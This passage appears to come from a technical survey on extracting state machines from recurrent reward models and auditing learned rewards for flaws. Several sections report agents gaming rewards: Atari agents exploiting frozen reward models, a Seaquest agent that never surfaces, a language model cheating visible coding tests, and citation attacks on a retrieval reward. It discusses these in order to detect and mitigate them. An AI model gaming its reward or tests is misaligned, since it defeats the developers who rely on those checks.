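The side-by-side test compares the extracted machine with the task, but the model was trained only to match labels, which may be consistent with several tasks.

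Consider trajectories of two steps, each labelled with its return, where the return is 1 for `k` then `t` and 0 for everything else. The ordinary Key machine fits these labels by paying 1 at the `t`. A different machine pays 1 straight away if the first symbol is `k`, and takes the 1 back if `t` doesn't follow:

| Trajectory | Label | Machine that pays at `t` | Machine that pays at `k` |
|---|---|---|---|
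| `k t` | 1 | 0, then 1 | 1, then 0 |
| `k k` | 0 | 0, then 0 | 1, then −1 |
| `k n` | 0 | 0, then 0 | 1, then −1 |
| the other six | 0 | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 |

Both machines fit all nine labels, so more data of the same kind can't distinguish them. A reward that depends on history has three unknown values for the first step and nine for the second. With twelve unknowns and nine labels, three unknowns remain free, one for each possible first symbol.

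Choosing the smaller machine gives the right answer here, because rewarding at `t` takes two states and rewarding at `k` takes three. It would give the wrong answer if the judge did reward picking up the key.

Labels on prefixes, the unfinished beginnings of trajectories, distinguish the two machines, because the prefix `k` has a return of 0 under one and 1 under the other. In general, the reward for step $t$ is the label on the first $t$ steps minus the label on the first $t-1$ steps, so labels on all prefixes determine every step reward.

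Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove general versions of both points. Returns of all possible trajectory fragments determine the reward on every transition that the environment allows. Returns of whole trajectories from the start leave the reward open to potential shaping, which changes a reward $R$ into

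$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after the step, $\gamma$ is the discount (the factor that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay) and $\Phi$, the potential, is any function of the state that is 0 at the start. Their theorems are about Markovian rewards, so to use them here we have to include the machine's state in the environment's state. The machine that gives its reward at `k` is the Key machine with $\gamma=1$ and a potential of 1 after an opening `k`.

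### When the ambiguity matters

Potential shaping leaves an agent's best behaviour unchanged, so the ambiguity seems harmless. According to Skalse and colleagues, a source of data is good enough for a purpose exactly when any two rewards that produce the same data also produce the same result for that purpose. Whole-trajectory labels meet this condition for agent training if they discount rewards in the same way as the agent does.

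The discount used to label trajectories often differs from the one used to train agents. Early and colleagues labelled trajectories with undiscounted sums of reward, then trained agents with a discount of 0.99. Suppose a model of their Key task adds an extra 1 to the reward when the agent picks up the key at step 30, and subtracts 1 at step 100, the last step. The two cancel in the undiscounted sum, so the model still fits every return label. But at step 30 the agent discounts the later loss to $0.99^{70}\approx0.49$, so it gains about 0.51 by picking up a key that it never uses. If an episode can end early, as in their Lunar Lander task when the craft leaves the screen, the agent may avoid the loss altogether.

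Such a model would have to count to 100 to repay on time, which takes far more memory than the Key rule. I therefore expect training to favour the Key rule, though that isn't guaranteed. Early and colleagues' Timer models learned to count to 50 with a hidden state of two numbers.

An analyst can check whether a difference between two machines is only a matter of timing. For each arrow between pairs in the side-by-side search, let $d$ be the extracted machine's reward minus the task's. Then look for a number $\Phi$ for each pair such that

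$$d=\gamma\,\Phi(\text{next pair})-\Phi(\text{current pair}).$$

With $\gamma=1$, the test sets $\Phi$ to 0 at the start and adds up the reward differences along each path. If every path to a pair gives the same total, the machines differ by potential shaping. The machine that gives reward at `k` passes. The forgetful machine fails because a path can reach (B, none) with a total of 0, and another `t` adds −1 and leads back to the same pair, so $\Phi$ there would have to be both 0 and −1. Passing is reassuring only if episodes end where $\Phi$ is 0, because otherwise the machines give different total rewards.

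Comparisons constrain the machine less than return labels do. If all the clips have the same length, adding 0.04 to every step reward, as the fourth faulty machine in the fidelity example did, raises every return equally and changes no comparison.

Prefix labels take more work to collect, since one 100-step trajectory needs 100 labels. Human judges may also label prefixes by more than what has happened so far. Early and colleagues mention psychological findings that people judge by what they expect to happen next as well as what they have seen. A person who watches an agent pick up the key may give it credit for the treasure to come. The prefix labels would then accurately record that person's judgement, and they would describe the machine that gives reward at `k`.

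### Equivalent machines in work on learning from policies

Researchers who infer reward machines from behaviour face a harder version of this ambiguity, because they see neither rewards nor returns. Shehab and colleagues' 2025 method observes how an agent acts after each sequence of symbols. The agent is optimal for a goal that also rewards some randomness in its actions. If it acts differently in the same place after two sequences, those sequences must lead to different machine states. A constraint solver then finds the smallest machine in which the two sequences in every such pair lead to different states.

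At best, extraction recovers a machine up to policy equivalence. Two reward machines are policy-equivalent in an environment if their optimal agents act identically after every history that the environment can produce. Machines that give the same rewards on every sequence are a special case.

In the patrol task, all six solutions the method found were the true machine with its states renamed. The method did less well on a block-stacking task, where the robot had to build arrangement *a* and then arrangement *b* without passing through a forbidden arrangement, *d*. Success earned a reward of 1 on every later step, while passing through *d* earned 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. Once the robot has succeeded or failed, its actions no longer affect the reward, so it acts at random in both cases and its behaviour can't be used to tell them apart. More than 1,000 four-state machines fitted the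 data, and so did a three-state machine, which has one state fewer than the true one.

A reward model is easier to study in this respect, because an analyst can run it and read off the rewards. In the block task, success and failure would appear as 1 and 0. The ambiguity arises earlier, when the model learns from the labels. Policy equivalence is still useful as a looser standard for comparing the extracted machine with the task. The two are equivalent in this sense if an agent trained on one would behave like an agent trained on the other.

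Shehab and colleagues (2026) do not assume that the symbols are known. On a patrol task, they recovered both the machine and the labelling. They found 36 solutions, one for each combination of the six ways to name the states and the six ways to name the symbols. Renaming states doesn't affect the side-by-side test, but the two machines must use the same symbols.

The same paper describes a way to choose questions that would suit prefix labels. With histories of length 6, there were 1,152 candidate machines. The algorithm looked for pairs of histories that about half the candidates sent to the same state and half to different states, then checked the agent's behaviour after them. Five perfect halvings would reduce 1,152 candidates to 36. Real questions are less efficient, and the algorithm could ask up to 250 each time it lengthened the histories by a step. By length 13, comparing 200 candidates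 at a time, it had narrowed the full set to the correct 36 in 96.6% of runs, while random questions left 378 on average. If several machines fit all of a reward model's return labels, an analyst could likewise find the prefix that divides them most evenly and ask the judge to label it.

### Early and colleagues' reward models

The closest evidence on recurrent reward models themselves is Early and colleagues' analysis of their LSTMs. They tested return predictions and step rewards separately, using trajectories held out from training. These are mean squared errors on the Key task, averaged over ten training runs:

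| Model | Return error | Step-reward error |
|---|---|---|
| Instance Space NN (no memory) | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| Embedding Space LSTM | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| Instance Space LSTM | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| CSC Instance Space LSTM (skip connection) | 0.391 | 0.001 |

The Embedding Space LSTM predicts returns best, but its step rewards are about as bad as those of the model with no memory. The two-step example would lead you to expect this, although the LSTM's step-reward error varied a lot between runs (standard error 0.008). Early and colleagues say this is because training never adjusted its step rewards directly.

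The skip-connection model's return error is also larger than its step error would suggest if its errors on the 100 steps were unrelated. A step error of 0.001 would then give a return error of about 0.1, but the actual figure is nearly four times that. Errors within a trajectory therefore probably tend to have the same sign, as they would if the model misjudged whether the agent has the key.

In Lunar Lander, the return labels did not determine the step rewards during training. All true rewards in that task are positive, but many models predicted some negative rewards and offset them with higher positive ones. The researchers had to change the last layer to discourage negative outputs, and even then they reported only the better half of the models.

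A mismatch between the learned reward and the true rule doesn't always hurt performance. In Lunar Lander, the skip-connection model gave more reward for the upper half of the hover zone, while the true rule rewards the whole zone equally. Agents trained on the model hovered better than agents trained on the true rule. Early and colleagues suggest that agents that stay high are less likely to drop out of the zone by accident.

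Every LSTM had a hidden state of two numbers so that it could be plotted. In the Key plot for the best skip-connection model, the hidden states split between key and no key, and also by horizontal position. The second split corresponds to the agent's two starting zones.

Early and colleagues then ran hand-made trajectories through the model and followed its hidden state across the plot. In two trajectories, one from each starting zone, the agent fetched the key and then went to the treasure. The hidden state jumped when the agent picked up the key and again when it entered the treasure. In another, the agent passed through the treasure before fetching the key, and the hidden state moved to a separate region for "in the treasure, no key".

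In the last case, the agent entered the treasure without the key and stayed there. The hidden state gradually moved into the region for "in the treasure, with key", as if the agent had picked up the key. Early and colleagues suspect that their data filters made time in the treasure correlate with having the key, and they suggest adding a category for treasure visits without the key.

This was the best of the ten skip-connection models by step-reward error. The researchers call the trajectory an extreme outlier. That is true in the training data, but an agent that heads straight for the treasure and waits would produce it routinely. A faithful machine would represent the fault as a chain of no-key states, linked by `t`, that ends in the key state. If the drift took five steps, the side-by-side search would return six `t`s in a row.

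The plots show only part of the memory. Their two axes are the two numbers in the output vector, and the paper never mentions the two numbers in the cell vector. The cell vector can change gradually while the output vector stays almost still, so a clean gap between "key" and "no key" on the plot doesn't show that the whole memory is stable. The slow drift could have started in the cell vector. Anyone who repeats the analysis should record all four numbers.

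### Whether training on rewards teaches the task's states

Early and colleagues compared hidden states with the task by eye. The match can also be measured with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained to predict the task's true state from the network's activations. The analyst then tests the probe's accuracy on new trajectories.

Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, applied a probe to a network that is close to a reward model. Their predictor reads the beginning of a trajectory and estimates the probability that the agent will complete the task. Its labels are therefore prefix labels, although they describe the future instead of the reward so far. The network uses Mamba, which, like an LSTM, carries a state from step to step. On two tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, the probe identified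 the task's state with 99.6% accuracy. On a grid-world task that requires unlimited counting, its accuracy averaged 94.1%, with a spread of about 10 points.

Their theory explains when to expect this. If different task states always give different chances of success from the same place, an accurate predictor has to tell them apart. It can merge two states with equal chances, even if the agent should act differently in them. A reward model, by contrast, has to separate histories whose future rewards can differ.

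A successful probe also doesn't mean that extraction will succeed, because the probe learns from the true state labels, as the logistic regression in the clustering experiments did.

Agents that learn only from rewards did much worse in Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*. Each task there is a hidden DFA. At every step, either the agent or chance picks a symbol, with equal probability, and the agent earns 1 if the DFA ends in an accepting state. The agent sees the symbols but not the state. Allchin scores the probe by

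$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{probe accuracy}-\text{share of the most common state}}{1-\text{share of the most common state}}.$$

If the most common state accounts for 40% of steps and the probe is right on 70% of steps, recovery is 0.5. Allchin counts the task as failed if recovery is below 0.5.

The networks were capable of representing the states. When Allchin trained GRUs directly on the true state at each step, they predicted it with an accuracy of 1.00, even on sequences four times longer than those in training. The same kind of network trained on rewards often didn't learn it. Allchin tested 153 randomly generated DFAs, with five training runs for each:

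| Type of DFA | Tested | Failed the state probe | State learned, but low reward | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 103 | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| Other | 50 | 20 | 13 | 17 |

In a permutation automaton, no symbol sends two different states to the same state. In the two-state parity machine, for example, a 1 swaps odd and even and a 0 leaves them unchanged. The network can never discard anything, because every earlier symbol still matters. Allchin suggests this also makes it hard to learn from a reward at the end. One random symbol after the agent's choice makes odd and even equally likely, so the final reward carries no information about that choice. This is a candidate explanation, and its proof assumes the agent's later choices ignore what happened in between.

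The Key machine isn't a permutation automaton, because `k` sends both A and B to B. Timer and Charger aren't either, because their counts stop at a maximum. The Moving task is a permutation automaton, because its 80 states form a cycle. But its state depends only on time and its rewards can arrive at any step, so Allchin's explanation doesn't apply to it.

These are agents, and a reward model learns differently. It receives a label for every trajectory and adjusts its predictions directly, without having to discover good behaviour. One of Early and colleagues' toy datasets suggests that this difference matters. In Push Switch, pressing a switch flips a hidden setting that decides whether the current value counts as reward, so the hidden state is a permutation automaton with two states. The Instance Space LSTM learned it from returns alone, with a step-reward error of 0.021, compared with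 0.206 for the Embedding Space LSTM. But the sequences had only 10 to 20 steps, and the reward depended on the hidden setting at every step. A judge who gives a single verdict on a long trajectory supplies much less information. Allchin's 1.00 can't be used to predict results in that case, because those GRUs were given the true state at every step, which no human judge provides.

Allchin's method of separating the possible failures also applies to reward models with a simulated judge. An analyst can measure the reward error, probe for the true state, and train a copy of the network directly on the true states to see whether the network can represent them. If the copy succeeds but the probe doesn't find the true state in the reward model, the problem is the labels or the training, not the size of the network.

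In Allchin's tests, agents rarely earned high reward without representing the task's state. Of the 106 cases where an agent failed the probe on a task, only 2 reached 85% of the best possible score. If reward models behave the same way, most of those that miss the task's states will also have noticeably high return errors, and the extracted machine is needed to catch the few that don't.

A network can hold information that its output barely uses. On a task that required the sequence to end in 1000, for example, the probe found the state but the agent received only 41% of the best possible reward. Allchin tests whether the network uses the state by editing the activations so that the probe detects a different one, then checking whether the agent's action changes to match. For a reward model, the analyst would change the hidden state from "no key" to "key" and check whether the model outputs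 a reward of 1 for the next `t`.

A reward machine may also need much less memory than an agent needs to earn the reward. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) trained agents to find an invisible path, where a wrong step sends the agent back to the start. The agent has to remember the path, but it only receives a reward of 1 for success. A reward machine for this task doesn't need to record the path, so an analyst shouldn't count the missing path as an error. The agents learned more when they were rewarded for progress along the path, with one architecture's success rate rising from 16% to 75%.

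### The missing experiment

A search of preprints found no study that extracts a full automaton from a recurrent reward model, although one may exist elsewhere. The nearest studies extract machines from policies (Koul and colleagues) or from language recognisers (*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*). Early and colleagues present plots but do not extract a machine.

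The experiment would take little work, because Early and colleagues have published their code and trained models, and the rule behind each task is known exactly. Someone could record all four memory numbers of the ten skip-connection Key models, extract a machine from each and compare it with the two-state Key machine. The comparison should find the drift in the best model and show how many of the other nine share it.

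## Using the machine to audit a learned reward

An auditor without a hand-written task machine has to read the extracted machine and test what they find. They list the transitions that give reward, check the machine against written requirements, look for loops that give reward without progress, work out what the best policy would do, and replay every finding in the original network.

The running example is a Key model with an invented flaw. It has learned the task, but it also pays 0.2 for every step the agent spends in the key zone once it holds the key. A faithful Mealy machine for this model still has two states:

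| State | on `k` | on `t` | on `n` |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no key yet | go to B, pay 0 | stay in A, pay 0 | stay in A, pay 0 |
| B: key held | stay in B, **pay 0.2** | stay in B, pay 1 | stay in B, pay 0 |

An ordinary test on held-out returns could easily miss this. The predicted return of a trajectory with three such steps is 0.6 too high, but Early and colleagues' skip-connection models already had a typical return error of about 0.63 on the Key task.

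### Listing what pays

For each transition, the auditor records the reward, how much it varies, and how many recorded trajectories used the transition. Only two of the flawed machine's six transitions give a reward, so the 0.2 is easy to spot. The list should also include negative rewards, because an agent will change its behavior to avoid them.

The auditor then watches real trajectories for each transition that gives reward, including those with the highest and lowest rewards. If no recorded trajectory used a transition, it may be an artefact of minimisation, and the auditor should run the network on a sequence that follows the transition before drawing conclusions from it.

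When a reward model learned from comparisons, the auditor should compare each reward with that of an uneventful step, not with zero. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained memoryless reward models on comparisons of short clips from nine games and rescaled the outputs to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05. If a Key model rewards treasure on 2% of steps, this rescaling gives each treasure step 0.35 and every other step −0.007. Over 100 steps, the small penalty cancels the reward from two treasure steps, and it gives an agent a reason to end an episode early if it can.

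People who watch trajectories also tend to name the states, and these names are guesses. Danesh and colleagues used pruning tests to show that their Atari policies did not need the screen as input. They compare a policy with an unnecessary branch to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes by checking whether the temperature is odd or even. A passenger could wrongly conclude that temperature matters for driving.

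They got clearer readings by plotting the raw observations behind each decision. One of their policies balanced a pole on a moving cart, and its pruned machine had four states and two decision points. The plots showed that the machine switched from pushing left to pushing right when the pole's velocity passed a threshold, a sensible way to slow the pole down.

For the Key model, the auditor can plot the agent's position at every step where the hidden state moves from region A to region B. "Key held" is a fair name for region B if the points fill the key zone and stop at its edges, but "has been near the bottom" is better if they spread across the bottom of the square. The auditor can also give a colleague only the named machine and some fresh trajectories, then compare the colleague's predicted rewards with the network's. These trajectories should include some for which rival names imply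 different rewards, such as a walk that passes just beside the key zone and then enters the treasure.

### Checking written requirements

People who can't write down the whole reward can often write down part of what they want. For example, "no treasure reward without the key" can be written as a machine with two states, one for "no `k` so far" and one for "`k` has occurred". The auditor runs this machine alongside the extracted one and searches the reachable pairs of states for one where no `k` has occurred and `t` is still rewarded.

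The flawed Key machine passes the check because only two pairs are reachable, and `t` gives a reward of 0 in the pair without a key. The requirement doesn't cover waiting in the key zone, so the check can't find that flaw. It would catch the slow drift in Early and colleagues' best model, which eventually rewards an agent for waiting in the treasure zone without the key.

Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, run this kind of check while L* is still building the machine. Each time L* proposes a machine, they search it for a sequence that breaks the requirement and run the network on that sequence. If the network breaks the requirement too, the error is real and the search stops. Otherwise, L* uses the sequence as a counterexample to improve the machine. If the proposed machine satisfies the requirement, they test random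 sequences to see whether the network accepts any that the machine rejects.

They tested the method on LSTMs that had learned 30 random languages, with 138 requirements in total. Each requirement was a DFA describing which strings the network may accept. They compared it with plain random testing and with extracting a complete machine before checking it, and gave each run ten minutes:

| Method | Requirements with an error found | Average time | Average length of the failing sequence | Average queries |
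|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 122 | 92 s | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extract first, then check | 30 | 444 s | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Check each proposed machine | 109 | 21 s | 11 | 28,318 |

Random testing found the most errors, but it is hard to tell what went wrong from a failing sequence of 111 symbols. Extracting the machine first did badly because the time went into refining the machine, which had 319 states on average, compared with 26 for the combined method. A rough machine is enough to find a suspicious sequence, which can then be checked by running the network on it.

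A passed check is weaker evidence. With Khmelnitsky and colleagues' settings, a pass gives 99.95% confidence that the network breaks the requirement on fewer than 0.05% of randomly drawn sequences. That gives little assurance about an optimising agent, which doesn't choose its sequences at random. The networks they tested were also language recognisers, which only accept or reject a sequence, and they left Moore and Mealy machines to future work. For a reward model, "accept" could mean that the last step's reward is above 0.5.

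### Loops that pay without progress

A bonus that the agent can collect once adds a fixed amount to the return, but a loop with positive reward adds more the longer the agent stays in it, so the auditor should search for loops separately. To do this, the auditor removes the transitions that the task is meant to reward and looks for any remaining loop whose rewards add up to more than 0. In the flawed machine, removing `t` from state B leaves the `k` loop, which gives a reward of 0.2 per step.

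A loop through several states can let an agent collect reward without completing the task, even if no single transition looks wrong. Suppose a model gives a reward of 0.3 when the agent picks up the key, but its state stops recording the key after three steps of open floor. The sequence `k n n n` returns the machine to its starting state with a total reward of 0.3, so an agent that repeats it for 100 steps collects 7.5 without visiting the treasure. If the model gave −0.3 when its state stopped recording the key, the loop's rewards would sum to 0, as potential shaping requires when there is no discount.

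The auditor should run each suspicious loop many times in the network itself. Khmelnitsky and colleagues did this for their 109 errors. They looked for loops along each failing sequence, repeated each loop between 1 and 100 times, and ran the network on every version. When more than 20 of the versions still failed, they declared a "faulty flow". They found one for 81 of the errors. In one case, the network wrongly accepted `abce` repeated any number of times up to 100 and followed by `e`. With a reward model, the auditor should log the reward after every repetition, since it may fade or grow as the hidden state drifts.

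### What the best policy would do

The table shows that the model rewards waiting near the key, but not whether an agent would wait there, because that depends on what other rewards the agent could get.

In a 100-step episode that starts with `k`, an agent that stays in the key zone earns 0.2 on each of the other 99 steps, or 19.8 in total. If $d$ steps of open floor separate the key from the treasure, an agent that leaves at once earns 1 on each of the last $99-d$ steps. Each step of delay gains 0.2 and loses 1, so the best plan is to leave immediately or never.

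| Floor steps to the treasure | Leave at once | Stay in the key zone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96 | 19.8 |
| 79 | 20 | 19.8 |
| 80 | 19 | 19.8 |

Staying is better only when $d$ is at least 80. In Early and colleagues' layout, the zones are a few steps apart, so the flaw wouldn't change the best policy. In a building where the treasure is 80 steps away, an agent trained on the same reward model would pick up the key and stay where it is. It would also do this at any distance if something blocked the way.

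The threshold depends strongly on the agent's discount factor. The 0.99 that Early and colleagues used lowers it from 80 steps to 70, and 0.9 lowers it to 16.

Few tasks are simple enough to solve by hand like this, but the calculation is easy to automate if the auditor has a model of the environment. Let $s$ be the agent's place in the environment and $q$ the machine's state. In a deterministic environment, the best return obtainable from step $t$ onwards is

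$$V_t(s,q)=\max_a\Big[\lambda(q,\sigma)+V_{t+1}\big(s',\delta(q,\sigma)\big)\Big],$$

where action $a$ leads to place $s'$, $\sigma$ is the symbol for that step, $\lambda$ gives the machine's reward and $\delta$ its next state. $V$ is 0 after the last step, and the computer works backwards from there. (For a discounted return, it multiplies $V_{t+1}$ by the discount.) A corridor with 80 floor cells between the key and the treasure has 82 places. With two machine states, three moves and 100 steps, that makes 49,200 small calculations. The auditor then watches what the best policy does and judges whether anyone would want it.

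A flaw that looks harmless can still trap an agent that learns by trial and error, because training doesn't always find the best policy. Such an agent discovers the 0.2 as soon as it lingers near the key, but it gets nothing for leaving until it has crossed the whole floor. Ibarz and colleagues saw a similar problem when their human annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction. These labels created what they call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour instead of exploring.

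The researchers also saw the loitering problem in practice in Seaquest, a submarine game in which the player has to surface from time to time. The labels came from the game's score plus a small penalty for the end of a game. An agent that never surfaced had more time to shoot enemies, and the extra points outweighed the penalty. It scored about 500, against 12,400 for the same algorithm trained on the true score. The researchers also attribute the failure to the comparisons, which hadn't taught the model how much more rescuing divers was worth than shooting. An auditor can look for such traps by repeating the loitering calculation with a low discount factor, which imitates a short-sighted agent, and by listing rewarding loops, even those the best policy avoids.

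### Replaying the findings

Everything so far concerns the machine, so each finding needs a replay. For the loitering flaw, a scripted agent steps back and forth inside the key zone in the simulator, and the auditor feeds the resulting observations to the original network. The result decides what to do next:

- If the rewards add up to about 19.8, the flaw is real. The developers can label trajectories like this one, retrain the model and extract a new machine.
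- If the network pays nothing for waiting, the machine is wrong. The trajectory is a counterexample, and the auditor uses it to refine the extraction.
- If the simulator can't produce the trajectory at all, the finding doesn't matter for now, but it should go on a list in case the environment changes.

Developers should keep testing for flaws they have already fixed. *StoreBench* (2026), a simulated online shop for testing AI agents, has a test for every exploit that its developers found in 756 trial runs and a search of the code. They closed each exploit and rerun all the tests whenever they recalibrate. After the fixes, an agent built to use the exploits averaged 0.04, while honest trading strategies scored between 0.46 and 0.76. Reruns matter even more for a learned reward, because retraining can change the model's output anywhere and may bring back old flaws, whereas StoreBench computes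 its rewards with ordinary code that developers can patch in one place.

A reward model should be audited during training as well as before it. Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In three games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), the predicted reward climbed while the real score collapsed, because the agents had found loopholes. When labelling continued during training, such episodes were temporary, because annotators could immediately label the new behaviour as bad. The auditor should replay the collection after every update and extract the machine again when agents start behaving in new ways.

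### Model checkers on machines from recurrent policies

Researchers have already formally verified machines extracted from recurrent policies. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu) uses a quantized bottleneck to extract a finite-state controller, a machine that chooses actions. It then combines the controller with a model of an environment whose state the agent sees only in part (a POMDP). Once the controller has fixed how the agent acts, only chance remains, and the program PRISM calculates the exact probability of reaching the goal or the expected cost of getting there.

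When a controller fails its requirement, the calculation shows which combinations of memory state and environment state are responsible. The fix depends on how decisive the controller is there. A nearly random choice of action suggests that the network never learned what to do, so it needs more training data from those situations. A decisive but bad choice suggests that the controller has too few memory states. In the paper's small example, the agent can't distinguish three of the states. A controller with one memory state always goes up and reaches the goal a third of the time, short of the required 90%. Adding a second memory state allows the controller to alternate between up and down, which meets the requirement.

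When the extracted machine gives a sequence the wrong reward, an auditor of a reward model faces the same choice between a bigger machine and more training. The auditor can decide by running the network on that sequence. If the network gives the correct reward, the error is in the machine, which needs to be bigger; otherwise the network needs more training.

Carr and colleagues compared their controllers with controllers that had hand-designed memory and with two planning programs that compute near-optimal solutions. Results for the mazes and grids are expected costs, so lower is better, while results for the navigation task are probabilities of reaching the target without hitting an obstacle.

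| Problem | Environment states | Extracted controller | Hand-designed memory | Best planning program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, size 5 | 23 | 13.29 | 14.40 | 12.04 |
| Maze, size 10 | 38 | 23.02 | 100.21 | no result |
| Grid, size 25 | 625 | 35.32 | 531.05 | no result |
| Navigation, size 20 | 160,000 | 0.98 | 0.96 | no result |

The extracted controllers kept working on problems that were too big for the planning programs. Carr and colleagues describe the results as within 2% of the optimum, but that holds only for some of the small problems, and the gap is 10% on the size-5 maze. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* states that finding a controller that meets such a requirement is undecidable in general, so a failed search doesn't show that no controller exists.

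Lexpop, a framework by Hudák and colleagues, scales further. It trains a recurrent policy by reinforcement learning for about 23 minutes, then extracts a controller in two to eight minutes. The extraction uses either the imitator with discrete memory described earlier or Alergia, an algorithm that merges histories whose recorded futures are statistically similar. The model checker Storm then calculates the controller's exact value, whereas the network's value is estimated from simulated runs.

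The researchers compared Lexpop with Saynt, a planning program that searches for controllers directly, and gave Saynt 30 minutes per problem. On a pursuit task with 314,000 states, the extracted three-state controller succeeded with probability 0.84 and Saynt's with 0.58. On a smaller problem with 11,000 states, where agents search among rocks, Saynt did better, scoring −36.9 to the extracted controller's −48.7. The network scored −48.2 there, so the extraction caused little of the gap.

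Lexpop can also handle a whole family of environments. After each extraction, a program finds the variant on which the current controller does worst and adds it to the training set. On a drone task with 3,200 variants, the controllers' worst-case success rate averaged 0.59, compared with 0.01 for an earlier planning method. Choosing the training variants at random left a large gap between the network's results in training and the controller's worst case. An auditor could search over layouts in the same way. For the loitering flaw, the search would show that the best undiscounted policy changes when the treasure is 80 steps away.

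### A proof about the machine and a proof about the network

Both of these projects deploy the controller, so the proof covers the system that acts. After a reward audit, though, the network usually still assigns the rewards, and a proof about the machine doesn't guarantee anything about the network's rewards on sequences where the two disagree.

Proving things about the network directly is harder than proving them about the extracted machine. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) compares more than a dozen verification methods and lists recurrent networks for only two, one of which is controller extraction. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) proves that measuring exactly how much of a policy's memory space leads to a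 bad action is #P-hard, which means no known method can do it efficiently.

One existing method estimates the share of hidden states that lead to a bad action. It fixes one observation, collects hidden states that the trained policy produces, and trains a classifier to recognise similar ones. It then samples from the states the classifier accepts and counts how many lead to the bad action. For the Key model, an auditor could fix an observation inside the treasure zone, sample hidden states from histories without the key, and count how many produce a reward. This tests the network directly, without the extracted machine. But the result is a share of the memory space, so it can be tiny even if an agent that has found a loophole visits that part of the space in every episode.

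Marzari and Marchesini also criticise extraction because the number of discrete states grows exponentially with the size of the memory. This is a serious problem for grids. It is less serious for bottlenecks, which use few of their possible codes, and it doesn't apply to L*.

The other option is to use the machine itself as the reward. The agent then trains on the same object that the auditor checked, and it can observe the machine's state, which makes the reward Markovian. The machine is also easy to repair. Removing the loitering flaw means changing one table entry from 0.2 to 0, whereas repairing the network takes new labels, retraining and another extraction.

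However, the machine loses whatever the extraction left out, including useful distinctions the network had learned. If the network gave slightly more reward for a careful approach, and the symbols don't record care, the machine won't give that extra reward. The labelling function also becomes part of the reward, so an agent could learn to fool a camera-based key detector and earn treasure rewards without ever holding the key. Extraction may also lose more from better networks. In one of Hudák and colleagues' families of environments, the gap between the network and the extracted controller widened as the network improved.

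A compromise is to keep the network but clip its reward to within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the machine's reward at every step. Over $T$ steps, the clipped return $C$ and the machine's return $M$ then differ by at most $\varepsilon T$. If $\pi$ is the best policy for the clipped reward and $\pi^*$ the best for the machine, it follows that

$$M(\pi)\;\ge\;C(\pi)-\varepsilon T\;\ge\;C(\pi^*)-\varepsilon T\;\ge\;M(\pi^*)-2\varepsilon T.$$

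With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and 100 steps, the best policy for the clipped reward loses at most 10 under the machine's reward. If the auditor leaves the 0.2 reward for staying near the key in the machine and the treasure is three steps away, staying earns 76 less than leaving, so the best policy for the clipped reward can't be to stay. With the treasure 75 steps away, the difference is only 4.2, so the bound doesn't rule out staying. If the auditor sets the entry to 0 first, clipping limits the reward for staying to $0.05\times99=4.95$ per episode, whatever the network outputs. The guarantee still requires the labelling function to be right at every step.

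### Hand-written probes and trained adversaries

Auditors can also test a reward model without extracting a state machine. Early and colleagues' hand-written trajectories took little effort and exposed the slow drift in the treasure zone. Probes like these test only the cases their writer thought of, and averaging over them can be misleading.

*HERALD* (2026) illustrates both problems using a hand-written reward rule for AI systems that answer questions by looking up documents. The rule is meant to reward answers that cite documents the system retrieved. An attack that cited invented documents failed on all 593 questions, which puts its true success rate below 0.50% but doesn't show that it is zero. A second attack cited a real document that the system had not retrieved. It succeeded on 6.66% of questions when the attacker could choose the most damaging document. Because this attack lowered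 reward by 0.489 on average, an auditor who looked only at the average would have judged the rule safe.

An auditor can train a network to find attacks instead of writing them. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this with reward models for language models, which score a whole response at once and aren't recurrent. One language model, the Hacker, learns to get high scores from a frozen reward model. A small classifier, the Auditor, learns to separate the Hacker's exploits from good answers using the reward model's internal activations. The Hacker also gets a higher reward when the Auditor fails to catch it, so each improves against the other.

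Among high-scoring responses, the reward couldn't separate good answers, which averaged 0.91, from exploits, which averaged 0.89. The Auditor's average probability that a response was genuine was 0.89 for good answers and 0.21 for exploits. The reward model's activations therefore contained information about exploitation that its output didn't show, which is a reason to examine hidden states as well as rewards.

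Beigi and colleagues then trained ordinary language models with the Auditor reducing the reward for suspicious responses. In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model could pass coding exercises by cheating on the visible tests. It cheated 56.9% of the time under standard training and 18.4% with the Auditor. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's exploits, without the Auditor, reduced the rate only to 32.3%. Fixing the flaws found in one audit leaves others for the next agent to discover, so a retrained reward model needs a new audit.

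The method needs a frozen reward model with accessible activations. It targets accidental patterns in that model, so it can miss errors that came from the human labels. If the judges liked seeing agents wait beside the key, the 0.2 would look like a genuine preference. A person reading the machine would still see it and could ask the judges about it.

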